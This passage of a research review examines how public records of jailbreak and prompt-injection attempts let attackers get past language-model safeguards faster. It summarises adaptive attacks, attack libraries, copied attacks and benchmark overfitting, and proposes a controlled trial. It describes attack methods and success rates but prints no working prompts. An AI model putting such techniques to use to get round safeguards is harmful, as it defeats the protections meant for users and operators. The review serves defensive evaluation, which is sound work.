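where C is a constant, μ depends on the safest requests, and ν is larger when requests close to that safest level are rarer. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If even the safest request has a fixed chance of an unsafe response, the exponential term eventually takes over. With a chance of 1 percent, that term alone is below 1 in 20,000 after 1,000 responses. Halder and colleagues found that adding an adversarial string to the requests could move a model from the slow pattern to the fast one. This happened with the small model Llama-3.2-3B, while the stronger GPT-Turbo-4.5 kept to the slow pattern even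 under attack.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes both the power law and the meaning of the exponential phase. Biroli tried up to 10,000 altered versions of each of 400 harmful requests on two small open models. Rather than staying constant, the exponent rose from about 0.1 after two attempts to above 2 after hundreds of attempts. An exponential phase did appear, but Biroli attributes it to the finite list of requests. Once attackers have succeeded on all the easier requests, only the hardest one is left, and a single request always follows an exponential curve. As this explanation predicts, the exponential phase began earlier in smaller random subsets of the list.

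If Biroli is right, a surge of successes near the end of a large test may reflect the length of the list of goals more than the system, and goals left off the list could take attackers much longer to achieve. The evidence comes from models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the absolute rates are unreliable. People who checked a sample from one model found only 14 percent of the responses flagged by the main automated judge harmful. However, the drifting exponent also appeared under a stricter judge.

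These curves all assume that each attempt is independent of the last, so they don't account for attackers' learning, and Biroli expressly excludes adaptive attacks. The curves describe how a system fares against persistent but uninformed attackers, and informed attackers should do better.

The success rate p also depends on who is attacking. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* tested more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models and found that more capable models were better attackers. Suppose that one attacker in 100 is an expert who succeeds on half of all attempts, while the rest succeed on one in 1,000. A randomly chosen attacker with ten attempts has about a 2 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If an expert publishes a reusable attack that lets everyone succeed on half of their attempts, that chance rises to 99.9 percent. A wide gap between experts and other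 attackers makes a system look safe on average but makes publication more damaging.

### How much information a response carries

Learning from failed attempts can greatly shorten a search. A combination lock with three dials of 100 positions each has a million combinations. If the lock only opens or stays shut, a thief needs about 500,000 tries on average. If it also clicks when the first dial is right, and again when the second is, the thief can solve one dial at a time and needs about 150. Similarly, an attacker can work on three successive safeguards one at a time if each refusal reveals which safeguard stopped the attempt.

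Information theory measures such clues in bits. One bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Each bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities, so finding one combination in a million takes about 20 bits. The first try on the silent lock yields about 0.00002 bits on average, because the thief already knew it would almost certainly fail. The first try on the clicking lock yields about 0.08 bits.

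Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, use this idea to estimate the minimum number of queries that an attack needs:

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I(Z;T).

- N is the number of queries.
- ε is the chance of failure that the attacker will accept.
- T is the target, meaning whatever the attacker wants to find out. It could be a system's hidden instructions, or whether an attack will work.
- Z is everything the attacker sees in one response. Besides the answer, it may include the model's written reasoning or the probabilities it assigned to each token (a word or part of a word).
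- I(Z;T) is the mutual information between the two, or how many bits one response reveals about the target on average. If some queries reveal more than others, the bound uses the most revealing one.

For a 1 percent chance of failure, log₂(1/ε) is about 6.6 bits. At 0.01 bits per response, the attacker needs at least 665 queries. At 0.1 bits the minimum is 67, and at 0.5 bits it is 14.

The formula cannot be right for every target, although Kaneko and Baldwin present it as general. If T is a yes-or-no fact and one clear response settles it, the response carries one bit and the attacker is certain after a single query. The formula would still demand seven. It is sound when there are many candidates, and for that case Kaneko and Baldwin also give a fuller version. With K equally likely candidates,

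N ≥ ((1 − ε) · log₂K − 1) / I(Z;T).

For the million combinations, at 0.1 bits per response, this gives a minimum of 188 queries for a 1 percent chance of failure and 170 for a 10 percent chance. The number of candidates accounts for most of these queries, and the short formula leaves it out. *Active sequential hypothesis testing* (Naghshvar and Javidi, 2012) develops the general theory of choosing each question based on earlier answers. There too, the number of questions needed depends on both the number of hypotheses and the accuracy required.

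Even the fuller version of the bound gives only a minimum, and an attack can take many more queries. The bound is also hard to apply. *Daydreaming* (2026), which studies how outsiders can reconstruct an AI agent's hidden instructions, derives an equivalent bound but does not claim that it constrains attacks of 43 or 96 queries. Such a claim would require a proven upper limit on how much one response can reveal.

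The bound also fits some attacks better than others. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) distinguishes attackers who piece together hidden information from those who want to force one forbidden output, as in a jailbreak. The bound applies directly to the first kind. For a jailbreak, T most naturally stands for which of many candidate approaches will work.

### Tests on seven models

Kaneko and Baldwin tested the relationship on GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. They tried to extract hidden instructions, to jailbreak the models and, on the open models, to recover text the models had been trained to forget. The attackers saw either the answer alone or the answer plus token probabilities, written reasoning or both.

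When attackers could see only the answer, a successful attack took about a thousand queries. Seeing token probabilities reduced that to about a hundred, and seeing the model's reasoning reduced it to a few dozen. For jailbreaks, Kaneko and Baldwin say the median fell from thousands of queries to tens, although they stopped every attack at 2,000.

In adaptive attacks, doubling the information per response roughly halved the number of queries, as predicted. On a logarithmic plot, the predicted slope is −1, and the seven models had slopes between −0.97 and −1.03. Attacks that only paraphrased prepared prompts received the same extra information but did not use it, and their slopes ranged from −0.32 to 0.26.

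The results are good evidence that adaptive attacks need fewer queries when responses are richer, but they do not give providers a guaranteed safety margin. Kaneko and Baldwin estimated the information with methods designed to give a lower bound, and an estimate that is too low makes the minimum number of queries look too high. The models they tested are also old. *Spore* (2026), which applied the same framework to the extraction of private data, reports more than 1 bit per query on GPT-5.4, which is possible because the target was not a yes-or-no fact.

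### From one attacker to a public record

Kaneko and Baldwin consider a single attacker's queries. Extending their argument to a public record is an inference from their mathematics, and they neither prove nor test that extension.

Let H be the number of bits that an attacker needs, which is the top line of the fuller formula. Let J be the number of bits that the public record already supplies about the same target. The attacker's own queries only have to supply the rest, so

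N ≥ (H − J) / I(Z;T),

or zero if J is larger than H. In the example with a million candidates and 0.1 bits per response, H is 18.7 bits. If the record has narrowed the field to 1,000 candidates, it supplies about 10 of them, and the minimum falls from 188 private queries to just under 90. If the record contains the answer, the newcomer needs no queries to find it.

Publishing responses weakens per-user query limits. *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an account from Kaneko and Baldwin's university, MBZUAI, notes that a service which reveals I bits per query and allows N queries an hour limits an attacker's progress to N·I bits an hour. But if 100 attackers publish the responses they get, the group can learn up to 100 times as fast while each member stays within the limit. The actual gain will be smaller because many of their attempts will reveal the same information.

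Pooled responses can replace an attacker's private queries only if they are relevant to the system and goal the attacker is targeting. A thousand responses from another company's model, or about an unrelated goal, may be almost useless. They help to the extent that attacks transfer between models or goals, which is why a universal jailbreak is valuable.

A list of failed attacks alone gives the next attacker little help. On the silent lock, 1,000 published failures rule out a thousandth of the combinations, which provides about 0.0014 bits of information. Providing one bit would take 500,000 failures, while a single published success provides all 20.

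Results from search theory are similar. *Parallel Search with no Coordination* (Korman and Rodeh, 2017) compares searchers who never open the same box twice with searchers who do not communicate. When every box is equally likely to hold the treasure, a large group takes about twice as long without communication. Even if the searchers know only which boxes are likelier than others, they take at most about four times as long, plus a small constant. Sharing a list of opened boxes can therefore speed up a large group by a factor of two to four. A list of failed jailbreaks should help less, because an attempt that failed once may succeed on a retry.

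Failures are more useful to attackers when the full responses are visible, since one refusal may rule out a whole family of approaches. Attackers can also learn from failures which goals to avoid. In the earlier beta distribution example, 100 failures on one goal lower the expected chance that the next attempt succeeds from 1 percent to 0.33 percent. An attacker who would accept any harmful output can switch to another goal, but one who needs that specific output has learned mainly that it is hard to get.

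**Patches.** A patch makes part of the record outdated. If the owner of the lock resets one dial after someone publishes the combination, the other two positions are still correct. A newcomer who knows which dial changed needs about 50 tries on average, compared with 500,000 without the record. The record becomes worthless only if the owner changes all three dials. Similarly, a filter that blocks one published prompt leaves attackers with whatever the prompt revealed about the rest of the system.

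### Gradual and sudden decay

A public attack history can lower a system's measured robustness in two ways. Each response may give attackers a small clue, with every useful bit halving the list of candidates and so doubling the chance that the next attempt is right. Or the responses may give attackers no useful information until someone finds an attack that others can reuse.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives the probability that n different queries include at least one whose chance of a harmful response is at or above some threshold. That probability is 1 − F^n, where F is the share of queries below the threshold. If one wording in 1,000 works at least half the time, there is a 63 percent chance that 1,000 different wordings include one. The attacker may not notice it at once, since even a good attack can fail on the first try, but if the record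 includes the text, anyone can try it again.

An invented example can illustrate the difference between the two patterns. At launch, one attempt in 200 succeeds. Effective robustness is again the chance that the system withstands ten attempts by an informed attacker. In the gradual case, every 250 published responses give attackers one useful bit. In the sudden case, each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of uncovering a reusable attack that works half the time.

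| Attempts on record | Gradual: success per attempt | Gradual: effective robustness | Sudden: chance that nobody has found the attack | Sudden: effective robustness, averaged over many systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 94% | 90% | 86% |
| 500 | 2% | 82% | 61% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 43% | 37% | 35% |
| 1,500 | 32% | 2% | 22% | 21% |

Even gradual decay starts slowly and then speeds up, because each bit of information doubles the success rate. An evaluator who repeated the test after 100 attempts would probably not notice any change, but one who repeated it every few hundred attempts would notice the decline before it became steep.

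Sudden decay gives no such warning. Although the last column falls smoothly, each individual system stays at 95 percent until someone publishes the attack, then drops to 0.1 percent. If the chance of discovery is constant, a system that has survived 1,000 attempts is as likely to fall in the next 1,000 as it was in the first 1,000. In practice nobody knows that chance, and a long run without a discovery is some evidence that it is low, at least for the kinds of attack people have tried.

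Robustness should decay gradually when responses show partial progress, or when a system has many separate weaknesses that each help with only one goal. If 100 goals each need their own attack, each discovery causes a sudden jump in success for one goal, but the overall success rate rises in 100 small steps. Robustness should decay suddenly when responses show little beyond whether an attack succeeded and one attack works for many goals and users.

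Hiding reasoning, token probabilities and the cause of a refusal should therefore slow the gradual decay of robustness and delay the discovery of the first working attack. Hiding them helps much less once someone has published a working attack, because later attackers can copy it without learning anything from the responses. Protection then depends on how quickly the developer patches the system and how many parts of the attack the patch forces attackers to work out again.

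## Experiments that let attackers learn from earlier attempts

Most experiments on learning attackers compare static attacks with adaptive ones. The main example is *The Attacker Moves Second*, which Nasr and colleagues released in October 2025 and presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. The twelve defences they attacked are of four types:

- Prompting defences add wording that tells the model which text to trust.
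- Training defences show the model examples of attacks until it learns to resist them.
- Filters are separate models that screen inputs or outputs.
- Secret-knowledge defences run a hidden check and rely on the attacker not knowing about it.

### Static attacks against adaptive ones

Much of the testing used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI assistant handles tasks such as email and travel bookings while an attacker plants text in the material it reads. The static attack was a standard template, while the adaptive attack was a program that kept altering its more promising attempts, using up to 800 queries per scenario. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each attack succeeded.

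| Defence | Type | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
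| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Training defences did no better. Static attacks had a reported success rate of 2 percent against MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to ignore planted instructions, but the search program reached 96 percent. Against some other defences, Nasr and colleagues used an attacking model trained by rewarding it for success. Among training defences, it reached 100 percent against Circuit Breakers and succeeded in every case they tried against StruQ. It reached 98 percent against RPO, a prompting defence. Against Data Sentinel, a secret-knowledge defence, it switched the model to the attacker's task with over 80 percent accuracy, about what one would expect with no defence.

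The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence in place, so the zeros in the other rows are not evidence that the defences work. An adaptive attacker succeeded in three quarters of the undefended scenarios, using a median of 58 queries when it did. PIGuard held up best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini completed only 39 percent of its users' ordinary tasks with PIGuard running, compared with 74 percent without it.

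These results show that static tests are a poor guide to robustness, but they don't isolate the effect of learning from earlier attempts. The static attack uses one template, while the search program could make hundreds of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, 800 attempts would almost certainly include a success, so the number of attempts alone could explain a jump from 1 percent to over 95 percent.

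The trained attacker's progress is better evidence of learning. Against Data Sentinel, it did badly at first, then found a few attacks that partly worked and quickly refined them into one that worked fully. Against other defences, its scores rose smoothly. These two patterns resemble the sudden and gradual decay the theory predicts. However, this attacker received a score for every attempt, and public attack histories often lack such scores.

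Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could see the assistant's reasoning and actions after each attempt, but did not know which defences might be running. In the 29 scenarios with results from both people and the search program, at least one person succeeded every time, while the program succeeded in 69 percent. Much of this advantage came from the number of people trying. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the program.

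The success rate per attempt was much lower. In the contest's MELON challenge, at most 2.4 percent of submissions succeeded against any of the six models, yet participants found 69 working attacks on that defence.

He, Wang and colleagues later found a smaller gap between static and adaptive attacks in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (June 2026). They tested seven published defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and compared the most successful static attack on each defence with the most successful of six adaptive attacks. The average success rate was 21.7 percent for the static attacks and 41.8 percent for the adaptive ones. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign had looked strong on the static benchmark, but adaptive attacks succeeded against them up to 50 percent of the time. On Llama 3.1 8B, another small model, adaptive attacks raised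 the average success rate by 11.5 percentage points.

Part of the rise may be due to the choice of cases. The static attacks ran on 420 cases, but the adaptive attacks ran on only 40, which He and colleagues drew from the more vulnerable ones to save money. Their own defence, which they trained on a varied set of attacks, kept the success rate of all six adaptive attacks below 10 percent. Adaptive attacks therefore do not always succeed, although designers rarely attack their own defence as hard as others might.

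### The same budget, with and without memory

A fairer test gives two attackers the same number of attempts but lets only one of them see the results of its earlier attempts. *GPT-Red*, a July 2026 OpenAI paper by Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, reports such a test, in which an attacking model tried to make a GPT-5-series model break its developer's instructions. The attacking model received no further training during the test. It made its attempts either independently or in sequence, seeing the result of each before the next. The sequential attacker succeeded on more tasks, and its lead was largest when many attempts were allowed. However, it received unusually detailed feedback, including the target's full output, token probabilities and comments from judge models.

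*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) comes closest to a controlled trial of attacker memory. Its attackers and defenders are language models. In each "battle", an attacker gets up to 15 attempts to make a defender break a rule, for example by leaking a password or approving a forged request. The defender starts afresh on each attempt, while the attacker normally keeps a record of its attempts, the replies and whether each attempt counted as a success.

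In the control experiment, Jain and colleagues took that record away from half of the attackers. They ran three battles in each condition for every combination of three scenarios, two attacking models and two defending models. Attackers with the record won 13 of 36 battles, while those without it won none of 36.

The attackers without a record made 540 attempts and failed every time. If those attempts were independent, a success rate above about 0.55 percent per attempt is unlikely. The attackers with a record won 13 of 36 battles, which corresponds to about 2.9 percent per attempt, so the record seems to have raised the rate at least fivefold. That multiple is rough because the sample is small, the scenarios were selected, and Jain and colleagues shuffled batches of battles instead of randomizing each one. Two of the 13 wins are also doubtful, because the defender approved code that the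 attacker had already repaired. Removing them leaves 11 wins for the attackers with a record and none for those without.

The record contained only failures, because a battle ended with the first success. A list of failures alone would probably have helped little, but the attackers also saw the defender's replies, and more informative replies sped up attacks in Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments. Some of the benefit may also come from avoiding repetition, since a model with no memory of its last attempt may keep sending nearly the same thing.

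Memory helps defenders as well. In a separate experiment by Jain and colleagues, attackers won 31 of 54 battles when the defender forgot each attempt and 17 of 54 when it remembered them. An attacker who can open a new session for every attempt takes this advantage away from the defender while keeping its own record of what it has tried.

### Libraries of past attacks

Attackers can also apply what they learn from one goal to another. Several research groups have built programs that do this, and some have turned off the programs' memory to see how much it contributes.

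| Program | Target | Attempts or queries | Success with memory | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRedTeamer (2025) | GPT-4o | 16 queries on average with memory, 24 without | 69% | 43% |
| MemoAttack (2026) | Qwen3.5 | At most 80 attempts per goal | 93% | 72% |

*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that records how well each combination of attacks has worked and uses those records to choose the next one. The program started with a library of four attacks written by people, then searched recent research papers and added eight more, some taken from the papers and some that it devised from ideas in them. The full library succeeded on 82 percent of requests to Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 75 percent for the human-written attacks alone.

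That second comparison is unusually relevant here because published papers are a public record. The 7-point gain is modest and, with about 240 requests, not far outside what chance could produce. But the four original attacks were also public and included some of the strongest known at the time. The test therefore measures how much additional papers helped an attacker who was already well informed. A newcomer might gain much more from them.

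In *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran MemoAttack on 400 harmful goals in a row against one target. The average number of attempts it needed per goal fell from 19.7 early on to 10.9 by the end. If the average stayed between those values, the run took between about 4,400 and 7,900 attempts. Halving the attempts needed corresponds to roughly one useful bit of information, so the program gained about one bit over thousands of attempts. By this rough measure, the target's robustness decayed slowly. However, the program had an experienced attacker's methods from the start, and each goal was different from the ones before. A record of attacks on the same goal should help an attacker faster.

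A library can also be useful against a system that its builder has never attacked. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Against Agent*, built a prompt-injection program called PIMiner, which records what worked, where it worked and when it failed. It then attacks a new model with about ten queries per case, whereas attacking models trained by reinforcement learning often need tens of thousands of queries during training. PIMiner succeeded on 87 percent of 30 AgentDojo cases against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 53 percent against GPT-5.1 and 40 percent against Claude Sonnet 4.5. It keeps separate notes on the current case, on other cases in the same test and on earlier targets, and removing either of the last two lowered its success rate. Wang and colleagues also found that strategies learned by one attacking model worked for others, so a cheap model could use notes from an expensive one.

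Wang, Jian and colleagues (2025) report in *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants* that an attack program using stored experience had a 17 percent higher success rate than earlier methods and was 2.7 times as efficient.

OpenAI's GPT-Red stores its experience in the model itself. OpenAI trained it by having it attack many other models that were learning to resist, using about as much computing power as the later training of a leading model. In one test, GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 each attempted ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding assistant. Both could choose the order of the tasks and carry notes on what they had learned from one to the next. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept going. Because both had the same kind of notes, the test shows the value of GPT-Red's training rather than of the notes.

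Successful attacks can stay useful as the target changes. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) tracked attacks over repeated rounds and matched each new one to the most similar attack on the same goal in the previous round. The new attack succeeded 13 to 14 percentage points more often when the earlier one had succeeded. This advantage was about the same whether the defender was frozen or kept training against the attacker. The study did not randomly assign which attacks resembled earlier successes, so the resemblance may not account for the whole difference.

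### Reusing someone else's attack

The simplest way to use an attack history is to copy a successful attack, which requires no skill or search. Jain and colleagues resent the inputs from 62 successful battles, unchanged, three times to each of three models. The copies succeeded in 67 percent of trials against the model the attacker had originally beaten and in 12 percent against the other two. In the main experiment, live attackers with 15 attempts had won 11 percent of battles. That figure includes many scenarios in which nobody ever succeeded, so comparing it with 67 percent exaggerates the benefit of copying.

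Attacks transferred unevenly between models. Those that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 trials, while those that had beaten Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. Attacks found on a strong model may therefore be more dangerous to publish than attacks found on a weak one. Wallace and colleagues found a similar pattern across generations when they replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on a range of GPT models. The attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier models, so an organisation that keeps using an old model may be exposed to attacks discovered on its successors. In a separate test with nine target models, attacks that GPT-Red tailored to one model did not always work on the others.

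An attacker can also build a private history by practicing on a copy of the target, which keeps failed attempts out of the real system's logs. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description and a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After testing many messages in the simulation, GPT-Red attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

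All of these attackers are programs. The best evidence on human attackers comes from Tensor Trust, an online game in which each player wrote instructions for a language model guarding a virtual bank account and tried to break into other accounts. Players could read every attack on their own account, the model's reply and whether the attack had worked. In *What Victims Take Away*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024.

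Players reused 10 percent of the attacks that had beaten them, trying them on someone else within a week. They used 0.03 percent of the similar attacks that were circulating at the same time but had never reached them. Players rarely copied failed attacks, even when the reply began with "access granted" and the attack failed only because more words followed. In 23 percent of the successful takeovers that Chen and colleagues analysed, the attacker used an attack they had first seen as a victim. Players who were already attacking others did most of the copying, so the history seems to have helped active attackers more than it drew in new ones.

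The same history helped defenders. After a player changed a beaten defence, attacks of the same family became 24.5 points less successful against that player, relative to other players.

Chen and colleagues compared texts that players had seen with texts they had not, and the result is strong evidence that people copy from a visible history. But they did not compare players who could see a history with players who couldn't, so the 23 percent is not an estimate of how many takeovers the history caused. A player who copied a successful attack might have found another one anyway.

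### The missing experiment

None of these studies gives matched attackers the same budget with and without a public history. Static and adaptive attackers differ in the number of attempts as well as in what they know. The memory experiments hold the budget closer to equal, but the attacker learns from its own past, not from strangers. Copying tests use other people's attacks but leave out the attacker's own efforts. A trial to isolate the effect could run as follows:

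1. The evaluator freezes one version of the system, including its filters and settings.
2. Several separate groups of attackers each make, say, 1,000 attempts, and the evaluator records the attempts, responses and outcomes. This produces several independent histories.
3. The evaluator recruits new attackers who have never used the system, sorts them by skill and assigns them at random to two conditions.
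4. Informed attackers receive one of the histories. Uninformed attackers receive an equally long record of attacks on an unrelated system.
5. Everyone gets the same goals, the same number of attempts and the same time, including reading time, and works alone.
6. Judges who do not know which condition an attacker was in decide which attempts succeeded.

The unrelated record in step 4 lets the evaluator separate the effect of knowing about this system from the effect of learning how to attack language models in general. This control is needed because any collection of attacks teaches general technique. After the trial, the evaluator would compare the share of attackers in each condition who failed within the budget. For the informed group, that share estimates effective robustness.

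Several histories are necessary because robustness may decay suddenly. If one of ten groups happens to find an attack that works on everything, nearly all attackers who read that group's history will succeed, while those who read the other histories may gain little. A trial with a single history would show either a huge effect or almost none, depending on luck.

The number of attackers required depends on how robust the system is. If 20 percent of uninformed attackers and 40 percent of informed ones succeed within the budget, the trial needs about 82 people in each condition for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the success rates are 5 and 10 percent, it needs about 435 in each condition. These figures assume that attackers are independent, but attackers who read the same history are not independent, so a real trial would need more people.

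The evaluator could add conditions that vary the length of the history, to measure how fast robustness falls as attackers see more of it, or that remove the text of successful attacks, to measure how much the failed attempts help attackers. Testing a patched version too would show how much of the history remains useful after a fix. The goals can be harmless stand-ins, such as getting the system to reveal an invented password, so that nobody has to share working attacks on dangerous subjects.

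Trials with hundreds of skilled people would be expensive, but language models could play the attackers at much lower cost. Jain and colleagues have published their scenarios, scoring code and battle records. The remaining step is to add attackers that start with another attacker's record.

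## Experiments on defences fitted to published attacks

Developers also learn from attack histories, so a system may score well on a public collection of attacks only because it was fitted to that collection. Researchers have tested for this by comparing results on public attacks with results on new ones.

### A steep fall on new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrail models, which filter chatbot prompts, on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 that Young wrote for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, the best performer overall, classified 91.0 percent of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8 percent of the new ones. The margin of error on the new prompts is about 8 points, far too small to explain the 57-point drop.

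These accuracy figures count both the harmful prompts a model blocks and the harmless ones it lets through. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones, so a model that lets nearly everything through will score much better on the public set even if it has memorised nothing. The last two columns of the table correct for this, using estimates from Young's figures. The estimates assume that each model did as well on the ten new harmless prompts as on harmless prompts in general.

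| Guardrail model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91% | 34% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87% | 42% | 84% | 38% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51% | 25% | 22% | 19% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56% | 50% | 50% | 49% |

The mix of prompts explains nearly all of LlamaGuard's fall, but none of Qwen3Guard's.

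The new prompts also differed in kind. Harmful prompts in the public collections often ask openly for something forbidden, while Young's mostly present the request as research or ordinary business. One printed example asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and a guardrail model that allows it is arguably correct. Young also chose framings that seemed likely to work.

Publication also doesn't seem to make a prompt easy to catch. Across all the models, the error rate was between 9 and 28 percent on the plainly worded harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public collection. It was 57 percent on public jailbreaks that people had used in 2022 and 2023, and 77 percent on Young's new research-style prompts. The gap between the two public groups is therefore larger than the gap between the public jailbreaks and the new prompts. Young accepts that the fall in accuracy could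 come from a change in the kind of prompt, and does not claim to have proved that any model trained on the public prompts.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even starker result with the same weakness. A public detector scored perfectly on a benchmark that overlaps with public data, but scored zero on 200 JailbreakBench prompts, catching none of the harmful ones. The paper attributes this to memorisation, but the detector is designed to find prompt injections. JailbreakBench consists of harmless requests and plainly worded harmful ones, so there may have been no injections for it to find.

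Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, sent five public prompt sets to 13 open models and scored every response with five judging procedures. With the judging procedure held fixed, the rate of unsafe responses varied between prompt sets with a typical standard deviation of about 10 points. A gap of that size between an old prompt set and a new one is therefore weak evidence of overfitting.

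Changing the judge had a larger effect, with a typical standard deviation of about 16 points, but this difference is only suggestive because the sample had just 13 models. In the most extreme case, one judge classed 97 percent of the responses to a prompt set as unsafe, while another classed about 12 percent of them that way. A comparison of public and new attacks should therefore use the same judge throughout.

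### Changing one thing at a time

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, avoided the problem of unequal difficulty by testing detectors on the same prompts under two training regimes. The detectors were simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, and the data were 105,000 prompts from 18 collections. In the usual test, a detector trains on part of every collection and is tested on the rest. In Fomin's stricter test, it trains on all but one collection and is tested on the one left out.

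Fomin measured how often a detector gave a malicious prompt a higher score than a harmless one. With Llama 3.1 8B, the detector did so for 99.6 percent of pairs in the usual test and 91.2 percent in the stricter one. The share of pairs ranked wrongly rose more than twentyfold, from 0.4 to 8.8 percent. All the collections were public in both tests, so the difference came from what the detector had trained on.

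Some of the lost accuracy had come from quirks of the collections. Eleven of them contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a detector could classify their prompts correctly by recognizing the source. A separate classifier could identify the source 97 percent of the time. However, leaving out a collection also removes any kind of attack that appears only there, so part of the loss may be due to unfamiliar attacks rather than unfamiliar formatting.

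In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) rewrote requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used public collections, to sound less alarming while asking for the same thing. Across ten models, the average attack success rate rose from 3.9 to 87.5 percent on AdvBench and from 10.6 to 79.1 percent on HarmBench.

A low attack success rate on the original wording is therefore poor evidence that a model will refuse the same goal in other words. But the experiment does not show that the models had memorised the collections. The original requests are blunt enough that a model might refuse them without having seen them before, and the rewriting is itself an attack that might work equally well on unpublished goals.

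Golchin and Wetter also found that more than 45 percent of AdvBench's 520 requests were nearly identical to another request in the collection, so a model that learns to refuse one may get credit several times.

### Training older models on HarmBench

The most direct test of exposure comes from *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research that includes new experiments. Some newer models had resisted attacks on HarmBench goals much better than older models, and Xu and colleagues asked whether this was because the newer models had been trained on HarmBench. They deliberately trained two older models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on HarmBench. They used the same 13 attack methods on the HarmBench goals and on a new set of goals, which they had screened for overlap with HarmBench in wording and meaning.

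| Models | Attack success, HarmBench goals | Attack success, new goals |
|---|---|---|
| Two older models as released | 60.0% | 58.7% |
| The same two after training on HarmBench | 32.1% | 32.6% |
| Two newer models (o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 19.8% | 22.8% |

Training on HarmBench reduced attack success by 27.9 percentage points on HarmBench and 26.1 points on the new goals, or 47 and 44 percent in relative terms. Xu and colleagues mislabel the percentage-point reductions as percentages.

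The figures of 40.2 and 36.0 percent for the newer models are also percentage points, and measure the gap between these models and the untrained older ones on HarmBench and on the new goals respectively. About nine tenths of the newer models' advantage therefore carried over to the new goals. If these models had merely memorised HarmBench's goals, most of it should have disappeared, so leaked goals probably explain only a small part of their good scores.

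This comparison uses two of the most robust newer models. Two others released after HarmBench, DeepSeek-v3 and Qwen3-235B, did no better than the older models on either set of goals.

However, a model could do well on both sets of goals by learning to recognize the 13 methods, and might still fail against a fourteenth. The results for individual methods suggest that this is a real concern, because the benefit of training depended heavily on the method. One method, which generates variations on ready-made templates, succeeded between 62 and 88 percent of the time before training, depending on the model and the set of goals, and at most 10 percent of the time afterwards. Another, which works towards its goal over several turns of conversation, succeeded 76 to 82 percent of the time before training and still succeeded 58 to 70 percent of the time afterwards.

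The close match between 27.9 and 26.1 points is less secure than it looks. The results for the trained Mistral model on HarmBench are identical, for all 13 methods, to those for the trained Qwen model on the new goals. One set of results is probably a copying error, and the conclusion depends on which:

- If the figures belong to Mistral, training reduced attack success on that model by 35 points on HarmBench but only 18 points on the new goals. About half the benefit would then be specific to HarmBench.
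- If they belong to Qwen, training reduced attack success on that model by 20 points on HarmBench and 34 points on the new goals, so the benefit carried over completely.

The contrast between the two attack methods holds in either case.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the newer models are more robust mainly because of better safety training and testing, not benchmark leakage. But training the older models on HarmBench closed about 70 percent of the robustness gap on both sets of goals. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the newer models' robustness comes from training on public attacks more broadly. This training might also have made the older models more likely to refuse all requests, which a test with harmless requests would reveal.

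### Separating three effects

Suppose a developer updates a system after someone publishes a collection of attacks. The new version may have memorised the text of those attacks. It may also resist the families they belong to, meaning all attacks that use the same basic methods. Or it may have become harder to attack in general. To separate these effects, an evaluator needs three test sets and should run each on both the old and the new version, with the same goals, attack budget and judge. In this invented example, the three sets are equally hard for the old version:

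| Test set | Success on old version | Success on new version |
|---|---|---|
| Published attacks, word for word | 40% | 4% |
| Newly written attacks from the same families | 40% | 16% |
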